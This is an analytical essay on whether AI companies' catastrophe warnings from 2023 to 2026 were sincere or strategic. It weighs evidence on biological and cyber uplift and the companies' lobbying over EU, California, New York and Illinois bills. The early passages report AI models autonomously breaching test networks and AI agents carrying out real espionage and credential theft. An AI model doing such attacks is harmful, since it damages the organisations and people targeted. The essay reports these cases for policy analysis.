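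Three years later, the evidence is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, partly because cyberattacks are easier to test. Researchers can safely let a model attack a simulated company network from start to finish, but they can't safely stage a biological attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models.

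*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), which the institute published on December 1, reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was well secured and contained no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks cost a median of $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The conditions favoured the attacker because OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Even so, the institute considered the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

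Cyber misuse also has real victims. In November 2025, Anthropic described a probably state-backed campaign in which AI carried out attacks with little human direction. By September 2026, it was seeing criminals and lone activists do the same. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, criminals stole login credentials for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

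Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and nobody can say exactly how the attackers would have done without AI. The attackers also used less capable models than the ones Anthropic now restricts most tightly. The damage was far less severe than the catastrophes the company's policy describes, but the attacks harmed real people outside any laboratory or trial.

### The policies came before the proof

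Setting the companies' decisions beside the evidence available at the time shows how far ahead of it they acted.

| Date | Decision | Main evidence by then |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies promise to test for biological and cyber risks | Specialists find that models sometimes give expert-level answers in biology |
| September to December 2023 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their first frameworks | Newer models answer biology questions better than older ones |
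| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework | RAND and OpenAI find no significant uplift |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Claude improves attack plans in Anthropic's small trials |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity | Models attack networks in tests, and criminals use AI in real attacks |

When Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks in 2023, no published trial showed that a model helped would-be attackers more than the internet did, so measured uplift cannot explain why the first frameworks appeared when they did. The trials of January 2024 would also have given a company little reason to write one. OpenAI's trial, published the month after its framework, was inconclusive, but the company kept the framework.

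A steady improvement in the models can explain more of the change. Gryphon had measured such an improvement, and two months before Anthropic published its policy, it had reported that larger models seemed to contain more knowledge of dangerous biology. Forecasts such as Amodei's could then explain why the companies were preparing for capabilities that models did not have in 2023.

But someone had to decide to measure the improvement. If Anthropic had not sought out Gryphon, the models' knowledge of virology might have gone unexamined for another year. Two years later, developers still differed widely in what they chose to test. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a controlled trial with people only for Anthropic, though it left out OpenAI's 2024 study. Yet that summer Active Site was using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and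 Google DeepMind because they all did well on relevant biology tests. It is hard to explain by capability why companies with similarly capable models chose to study them differently.

The lack of trials with people at other developers is not conclusive evidence for the influence of worried staff either. Such trials are slow and expensive, a company can learn from a rival's results, and the other developers had cheaper tests of their own. A developer might also skip a trial because it had already decided to treat its model as dangerous.

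Rising capability also does not explain why companies singled out certain skills. Models were getting better at almost everything, including persuasion, yet OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and kept biology. When Amodei asked the Senate to give biological, cyber and radiological threats top priority in testing, he cited a "mix of imminence and severity". Testing a model can help show how imminent a danger is, but people at the companies had to judge how much weight to give a remote chance of mass death compared with frequent smaller harms.

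Rising capability explains what developers did from 2025 onwards much better than what they did before. Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it could no longer use its tests to rule out serious help to novices, and OpenAI restricted even its own staff's use of GPT-6 Astra after rating the model Critical. The measures became more burdensome as the test results became more worrying, which is what we would expect if capability drove the change. But the companies were applying rules they had begun writing in 2023, when they decided which results would oblige them to act.

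### Did later events prove the forecast right?

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. At the start of that period, the best models were giving Active Site's volunteers wrong advice about DNA, so they could not yet supply every missing step. By the end, Anthropic believed that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant uplift. If Anthropic's assessment is correct, the forecast came roughly true, though late in the period. A laboratory trial with 2026 models would be a better check, and it could still find that beginners fail for other reasons.

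Even a correct forecast would not by itself explain the decisions of 2023, because the explanation has to rest on reasons Anthropic had at the time. If someone sells all their shares on an astrologer's advice the day before a crash, the crash makes the sale profitable, but it doesn't explain why they sold or make the advice a good reason to sell. Anthropic had much better reasons than that. The explanation can include Gryphon's findings and Amodei's extrapolation, but not the results of 2026.

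Whether the early choice was justified also depends on what the companies knew then and what acting would cost. If, to use invented numbers, a testing programme costs $10 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage, the expected saving is $200 million. The programme is then worth its cost even though it will almost certainly prevent nothing. The same reasoning could justify spending on any imaginable disaster if the damage is large enough, so the case for testing depends on whether there is evidence for the 1 in 1,000 figure. In 2023 there was some evidence of this kind for biology and rather less for cyberattacks.

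Later events offer slight evidence about motive. If executives had invented a danger to distract politicians, it would be an odd coincidence for it to appear roughly when they predicted. The forecast's success is therefore evidence against the crudest version of the strategy account, in which the companies did not believe their own warnings. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that they saw a real danger coming and also saw what they could gain by talking about it.

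## What would companies gain by steering regulation toward catastrophe?

Critics of the AI companies describe two gains. The deflection argument is that talk of future catastrophe protects developers from rules and lawsuits over harm they already cause. The barrier argument is that such talk helps the largest developers obtain safety rules that start-ups and makers of open models can't afford to follow. Critics who make the first argument mostly want AI companies regulated more strictly, while those who make the second mostly want them regulated less.

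### Avoiding the cost of present harms

When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers. They wanted regulators to address what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. In June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said that the executives issuing such warnings could pause AI themselves if they wanted to.

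Emily Bender and Alex Hanna developed the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Bender, a linguist, had signed the reply with Gebru, and Hanna worked at Gebru's institute. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care among the real harms. They argued that corporate laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They also called the White House commitments of July 2023 toothless and criticised them for hinting at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones. The commitments did lack penalties, but they also covered bias and privacy.

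A developer could save a lot of money by persuading lawmakers to regulate pandemic risk before present harms. Rules on present harms apply to products already on sale, and the lawsuits over those harms have real plaintiffs, such as authors whose books a company used for training. A rule about pandemics costs much less at first, because most of its duties begin only when a model approaches some dangerous level of skill, which may never happen.

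Companies may also get to decide how much danger is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* compares AI with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr helped to invent risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now both estimate the risks and decide which to accept, and justify this by citing speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race with China. The criticism is fair when applied to the frontier safety frameworks, since each company chose its own thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West leave open whether anyone weakened safety standards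 on purpose.

The AI Now Institute, where both of them work, adds that most of the safety work that followed the warnings of 2023 was voluntary and led by industry. Officials at the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States worked on testing with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, and this work strengthened the companies' ties with government. Surveys and legislative records can help answer the separate question of whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms.

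### Keeping out rivals

The barrier version became prominent in the same year, mostly among people who build or invest in AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in start-ups, said in October 2023 that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already applied Yandle's term "bootleggers" to AI executives in June, arguing that they would profit from a cartel that the government protected from competition.

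Their argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose, for illustration, that testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but all of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. A law could also in effect ban open models if it required developers to monitor how people use a model, close users' accounts or withdraw the model, because developers can't do any of these once anyone can download it.

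The people making this argument had interests too. Meta was giving its models away, and Ng and Andreessen had invested in companies that strict rules might hurt. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of regulatory capture that seem to serve the accuser are sincere, and cite LeCun and Andreessen among their examples. An accusation from a competitor therefore deserves as much skepticism as a warning from a chief executive, though the accuser's interests are no reason to dismiss the argument.

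The two versions differ on what a company should want from lawmakers. If the aim is deflection, a company does best when legislators hold hearings about extinction and pass nothing, and any developer that fears lawsuits can benefit. If the aim is a barrier, the company needs a binding law, which would mostly help the leading developers of closed models. The pattern of who warned in 2023 fits the barrier version better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly kept their best models closed, and their leaders warned of extinction. Meta had plenty of present harms to answer for, yet its chief scientist ridiculed the warnings. But the three companies that warned also had worried founders, so sincere concern could explain the pattern too.

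### What experts said about capture

The barrier version is close to the original theory of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971. Stigler argued that established firms often welcome regulation because it keeps new competitors out. Later researchers added cases in which industry obtains weak rules, exemptions or lax enforcement. These cases fit the deflection version better.

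In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities, think tanks and foundations, none of whom then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. Only three of the 17 interviews mentioned using AI policy to affect competition. Two of those experts doubted that it mattered. One said that developers had not yet made enough of a business out of AI to want to protect it from competitors, and an economist thought that regulatory barriers made little difference when a training run costs a billion dollars.

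A former congressional staffer described a more modest tactic that avoids this objection. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to catch up while it spends nothing extra. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before most of their rivals, so a law based on those frameworks would have benefited them even if it kept nobody out of the market.

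The experts also identified the channels through which they thought companies were influencing policy. The table lists the six they mentioned most.

| Channel | Interviews out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Workshops that tell officials which risks matter |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money for university research centres |
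| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians' wish to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Companies can influence the agenda for regulation before there is a bill to lobby against. Officials who know little about AI rely on others to tell them which risks are serious and what good practice looks like, so a company with a ready answer can shape the rules that follow. One think-tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments essentially set the agenda for regulation. This is the best support for the critics in the interviews, because both documents gave prominence to biological and cyber risks.

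Most of the other examples had little to do with catastrophe. Companies told officials that regulation would let China win, that safety stifled innovation, or that open-source software drove economic growth. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treated the diversity of people in generated images as the main ethical question, when it was not even a small part of the problem. Companies can evidently distract regulators with minor present harms as well as remote disasters.

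Information management means deciding what outsiders get to know. The experts cited, among other examples, OpenAI's decision to reveal less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and companies' habit of publicising only their most flattering uses of AI. Anthropic also withheld the details of its 2023 findings on biological weapons. It had a good security reason, but the secrecy left officials with little evidence beyond the company's word. The former staffer compared arguing over such technical matters to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

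Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random. The interviews also took place before any of the governments the interviewees discussed (the United States, Britain and the EU) was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies influence policy than of how much influence they had.

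### The events of 2023

Critics of both kinds point to Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He proposed an agency that would grant and revoke licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. The testimony is the most convenient evidence for the barrier version, because the head of the leading company was asking the government to decide who may compete with it.

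Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source projects. But a start-up that caught up with OpenAI would lose that exemption, because it would cross the threshold and need a licence just as it became a serious rival. Still, somebody could support licensing simply because powerful models seemed dangerous. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman, also wanted an agency, though he often criticised OpenAI and had no leading model to protect. The AI Now Institute points out that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. That change fits better with the theory that he wanted to look cooperative than with the theory that he wanted strict law to keep out rivals.

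Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. Bender and Hanna describe the signatories as industry leaders, and Kayser-Bril attributes the letter to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both descriptions omit the many academics who signed, starting with the first two names on the list, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the most cited researchers in the field. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the danger and Bengio was a professor in Montreal, so neither had an AI company to protect from competition or lawsuits.

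Professors can gain attention and grants from an alarming message, but Hinton and Bengio had little need for more of either. Critics have a better reply from the former staffer quoted by Wei and colleagues, who said that companies often support people whose sincere views already suit them, rather than paying people to change their views. If so, Hinton's sincerity is little evidence of why Altman signed the same statement. Altman's signature is weak evidence of his motives in any case, since the one-sentence statement committed nobody to a rule, a deadline or an expense.

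Kayser-Bril focuses more on how politicians used the extinction statement. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. A few months after that, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The deflection version predicts this sequence, but European governments also had their own AI companies to protect by then, so the statement may not have been the reason for her push.

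On July 26, 2023, five days after the White House commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to support safety research, share good practice and communicate with governments. Only developers of the most advanced models could join. Bender called it an attempt to avoid regulation by claiming the companies could regulate themselves. The Forum is better evidence that companies wanted to deflect regulation than that they wanted to create barriers for competitors, since a voluntary body imposes no costs on start-ups outside it.

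Companies also had a practical reason to form such a body. If one developer finds that its model can help with a pathogen, its competitors probably need to know, but companies that coordinate too closely can break antitrust law. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has argued that uncertainty about the law discourages useful cooperation on safety, and that Congress could create an exemption like the one for sharing information about cyberattacks. Meta joined the forum in 2024, despite its chief scientist's earlier remarks about three executives at the founding companies.

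### Anthropic and David Sacks

In 2025 the barrier version gained a powerful supporter in David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. That October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", 404 Media reported. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that damaged start-ups (Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

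Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He added that the California law Anthropic had supported that year exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. The point about customers is weaker than it looks, because a barrier would hurt only start-ups that train their own models, and those are Anthropic's competitors rather than customers building apps on Claude. The exemption is a much better answer, because a company trying to keep out small rivals would not ask lawmakers to spare them. It is a weaker answer for open models, since some of the strongest come from companies too large to qualify.

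Amodei had told KQED, "We don’t want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." Anthropic's positions from that period may reflect this criticism as much as its original intentions, so they are a poor guide to what it wanted in 2023.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei replied in a long post that Anthropic had tried to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power but, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), blamed the enormous computing power that good models require. The economist in Wei and colleagues' study had made much the same point. If a competitive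 model costs a billion dollars to train, $20 million of compliance adds 2% to that cost.

Sacks responded to the post by comparing an AI regulator to the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn sided with Amodei on the principle. Large restaurant chains find food-safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The details of regulation matter more than this comparison suggests. Amodei favoured a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. That might work well, but anyone worried about capture would want to know who sat on its board. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, expressed this worry from the left. He thought Donald Trump was foolish to say that no regulation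 was needed, but he also didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

By September 2026 Sacks was combining both versions of the strategy account. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down if they were worried, as Whittaker had suggested three years earlier. He also told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products. The cartel charge is about competition, and the liability charge is close to what critics on the left had been saying since 2023.

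The request for an antitrust waiver has an innocent explanation. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. A company would need legal permission whether it wanted to pause with its rivals or form a cartel with them. Fear of catastrophe would be harder to accept as the reason for the request to replace liability, since a developer with that fear has no obvious need for protection from lawsuits.

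Anthropic's defenders treat these quarrels as evidence of sincerity, because a company interested only in profit would have changed the subject once the White House turned hostile. Amodei made a version of this argument in an October 2026 reply, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. He listed commercially costly decisions, including supporting state law when that was "politically perilous" and keeping very strong biological safeguards. Mowshowitz agrees that the listed decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

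Anthropic's results show little sign that its quarrel with Sacks hurt the company. Its annual revenue rate rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to a reported $65 billion by August 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that it went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Sacks also denied that he was targeting the company, and said that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use (Nolan (2025), *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Anthropic's reputation for safety may even have earned back any business it lost, since Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits that reputation with helping to win business customers. Still, Anthropic took a real political risk, which is some evidence against the barrier version for that company after 2025. It is weak evidence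 about OpenAI, or about 2023, when the White House welcomed such warnings.

### The comparison with tobacco

Kayser-Bril's version of the argument compares AI companies to the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. The executives decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly. In his view, AI companies also delay rules, but they do it by exaggerating future danger.

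One of his examples helps to explain why an industry might use both methods. Experts for Meta and YouTube recently told a court that the evidence was too weak to blame those companies' products for addiction. Denial is useful there because people who say they are addicted can sue. Nobody has yet died in a pandemic that a chatbot helped to start, so warning about one gives nobody grounds to sue. Unlike a warning about cigarettes, it may even be good advertising, because a model that could help someone design a virus can probably help a drug company too.

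Warning of catastrophe can still hurt a developer, as a cigarette company would have recognised. A government that believes the warnings may restrict the product. If a disaster happens, a developer that predicted it will struggle to argue in court that it was unforeseeable. Baker also complained that Amodei's gloom had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to new data centres. A purely self-interested executive would have had to judge that the benefits outweighed these harms, which is possible but far from obvious.

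Some of Kayser-Bril's history is also shaky. He finds it telling that the executives who signed the March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium, among them Elon Musk, did not observe one. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not signed it. He also writes that official lists of AI risks, such as American ones from 2016, never mentioned the collapse of society. But a White House report of October 2016 described the fear that superintelligent machines could wipe out humanity, noted that some industry leaders shared it, and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy. Some industry leaders were therefore voicing this fear, without much success, years before anyone proposed the AI Act.

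### What would prove intent?

The case against the tobacco companies is now based on their own documents. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of pages, which showed that executives had privately accepted much of the evidence they disputed in public. In a 1969 memo, a Brown & Williamson executive wrote that "doubt is our product".

An equivalent for AI would be a message in which an executive proposed talking about extinction to delay a rule on discrimination, or recommended a safety test because rivals could not afford it. Drafts of a public warning with lobbyists' comments would also be useful. Evidence that executives privately thought the danger was nonsense would be the most damaging, but the strategy account could be true without it, because people can exploit a fear they share.

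No publicly known document shows that AI companies planned to use warnings of extinction as a distraction, and Kayser-Bril offers none. OpenAI's early emails show that its founders privately feared AI. In a 2022 paper sent to European officials and obtained by Time magazine, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. This shows that the company wanted to avoid the costs of the AI Act, but not that it planned such a distraction. In October 2026 Mowshowitz discussed a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic wanted from legislators that year, but it doesn't show why the company's founders began warning of catastrophe.

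The closest thing to a private confession is hearsay from Baker, who said several people he trusted had told him of a remark by Amodei that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks observed that Amodei had not directly denied it. Anthropic has been open about some agenda-setting, saying that it gave money to the political group Public First Action partly to "raise the salience" of the debate over AI policy.

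The absence of a memo is only weak evidence against a written plan. Suppose such a plan would have had a 20% chance of leaking or reaching a court by now. That figure is invented, but the tobacco papers took decades to emerge. Finding nothing would then be 80% likely if the plan existed and certain if it didn't, so someone who started at even odds should move only to 5 to 4 against a written plan. The absence is almost no evidence against Kayser-Bril's preferred explanation, because executives who noticed that a frightening story worked and kept telling it would not have needed to write anything down.

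## What did the companies ask for when real bills were on the table?

Executives seldom write down why they warn of catastrophe, but once a legislature takes up a bill, they have to say which clauses they want. Between 2022 and 2026, AI developers lobbied over legislation in Europe, several American states and Congress. Some of the bills covered only mass casualties and very large losses, so the lobbying over them can show whether the companies that warned of such disasters wanted the law to address them.

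### Brussels and SB 1047

OpenAI was lobbying on the EU AI Act before it released ChatGPT. The draft law put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and some legislators wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk however people used them. OpenAI tried to stop this in a 2022 paper for European officials, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Google and Microsoft also lobbied against the idea. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, but it gave their developers some duties, including disclosing copyrighted training material.

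In May 2023, about a week after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He took the remark back within days. The strategy account fits this episode well, because OpenAI was inviting oversight of future systems while resisting duties on the product it was selling. But OpenAI's known argument in Brussels was about which companies should carry the duties, and did not rely on the risk of extinction or pandemics.

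California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was a purer test because its scope suited a company that wanted lawmakers to think about remote disasters. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only to harms such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. It did not deal with bias, copyright or the effects of chatbots on their users. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent the harms it covered. Fortune (2024) reported that an outside auditor would also check compliance every year, and that the bill would add legal obligations to the voluntary commitments companies had made at the White House.

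OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed Wiener's California bill. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that the federal government should handle the safety of the most capable models because it was a matter of national security. It was using the seriousness of the risk to argue against a state law meant to address it. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied that California had not waited for Congress on data privacy either, and that the bill asked companies to formalise safety tests they had already promised in public. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so in practice OpenAI was asking for no binding rule for some time.

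Anthropic asked for large changes. It wanted to remove a planned state agency and most of the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. Instead, the state would hold a developer responsible if a catastrophe occurred and the developer's safety plan had been inadequate. Anthropic was asking for liability in place of detailed rules, the reverse of what critics usually accuse the companies of wanting. The legislature made many of the changes, and Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it. Newsom vetoed it that September.

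The barrier version of the strategy account fits this evidence poorly, since OpenAI opposed a bill that would have bound only the richest developers. The deflection version can still be right, because it predicts that companies would rather have hearings than laws. But if OpenAI thought a law confined to catastrophe was worth fighting, defenders of that version have to concede that such laws are not the easy distraction critics describe. The evidence also somewhat weakens the influence account, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had founders and staff who worried about AI risk, and their companies' lobbyists opposed the bill anyway.

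### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which had no liability provisions like SB 1047's. It mainly required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. According to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, the industry still lobbied against the bill and changed its complaints to match the new text.

OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom that August, arguing that a developer that complied with federal or international frameworks should not also have to satisfy California's rules. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critic's reply to the letter, calls this regulatory arbitrage, in which a company picks the regulator that suits it best. That worry is fair for a weak federal agreement but less so for European rules, which are often stricter than California's. OpenAI also warned Newsom about the cost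 to small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." But few early-stage teams would have reached SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, writing that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. This looks like the tactic that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, in which a company gets the law to require what it already does. But OpenAI had also published a safety framework, and the law would have been about as easy for it to comply with. That ease may explain why Anthropic could support the bill, but it can't explain why OpenAI lobbied against it.

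New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it and said it would "be an eviction notice" for the state's AI start-ups. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* pointed out that the bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. Hochul signed it that December in a form much closer to California's law. By then, a requirement for outside audits had been removed because of industry opposition.

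### Illinois

In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in the Illinois Senate. OpenAI supported SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under it, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, follow the protocol before release, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

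This liability shield would have covered carelessness. Suppose a developer forgets to switch its biology filter back on after an update, and someone uses the model to make a weapon that kills 200 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the families could argue that a careful company would have checked. Under SB 3444, they would have had to show that the company caused the deaths intentionally or recklessly, and recklessness usually means knowing of the danger and ignoring it. If the same lapse had seriously injured 99 people and done less than $1 billion of damage, the shield would not have applied, so a developer could have been better off after a larger disaster.

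Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic called the bill "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the case, because the bill did not shield reckless developers or cover smaller harms.

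OpenAI clearly supported the bill at first. Its spokesperson said that it favoured such approaches "because they focus on what matters most", meaning the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems, and its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill. Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that Niedermeyer also argued against a patchwork of state rules.

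The liability shield in SB 3444 is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the strategy account, in which companies talk about catastrophe only to distract lawmakers from present harms. A company doing that would have little reason to worry about being sued over a catastrophe. The bill would not have helped OpenAI in a lawsuit over a novelist's copyright or a teenager's suicide. OpenAI's support for it suggests that somebody at the company thought a disaster was likely enough to want legal protection. This is only modest evidence, because free protection against a billion-dollar judgment is worth having even if the chance of needing it is tiny.

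Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill would have required large chatbot providers to publish a plan for protecting children and to report a child's death or injury to the state attorney general within 15 days, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. It would not have given families a new right to sue. Its text contains no clause making developers liable if a model injured a child or caused severe emotional distress, although Munis reported that it would.

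Even without that clause, Anthropic supported a bill that regulated both a present harm and catastrophe, which is the opposite of deflection. Anthropic had less to lose from the part about children than OpenAI did, because it does not allow under-18s to use Claude, while ChatGPT has many teenage users.

Within weeks OpenAI changed its position. In written testimony from May 2026, published in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward common national standards, and that some people had taken its silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement.

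The disavowal is real, but this explanation for the earlier support is weak. SB 3444 didn't require anyone to publish a safety protocol except as a condition for getting the shield, so without the shield the bill had almost nothing left to support. Its sponsor had also called it "an initiative of OpenAI". In the company's favour, the bill was a poor way to obtain lasting protection, because it would have lapsed as soon as the federal government adopted overlapping rules, which OpenAI said it wanted. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

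By then both companies were supporting a third bill, SB 315, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen had taken up in place of her own SB 3261. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and pay for a yearly audit by an outside firm in which they have no financial interest.

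| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm covered as catastrophic | 100 people, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Safety plan | Only as a condition of the shield | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk | No | Yes | No |
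| Plans to protect children | No | Yes | No |
| Largest penalty for a developer | None for failing to publish | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability for catastrophe | Removed unless intentional or reckless | No new liability | No new liability, existing remedies kept |
| Outcome | Stalled | Replaced by SB 315 | Became law |

SB 315 dropped two important parts of SB 3261, the child protections and a flat ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. It instead requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that Edly-Allen attributed her switch to "recommendations and red lines" in the talks, without naming whose they were. Both companies had hired lobbyists in the state capital.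 Anthropic also supported a House bill that kept the child-protection rules, so it is not an obvious source of the objections, but no public record shows who objected.
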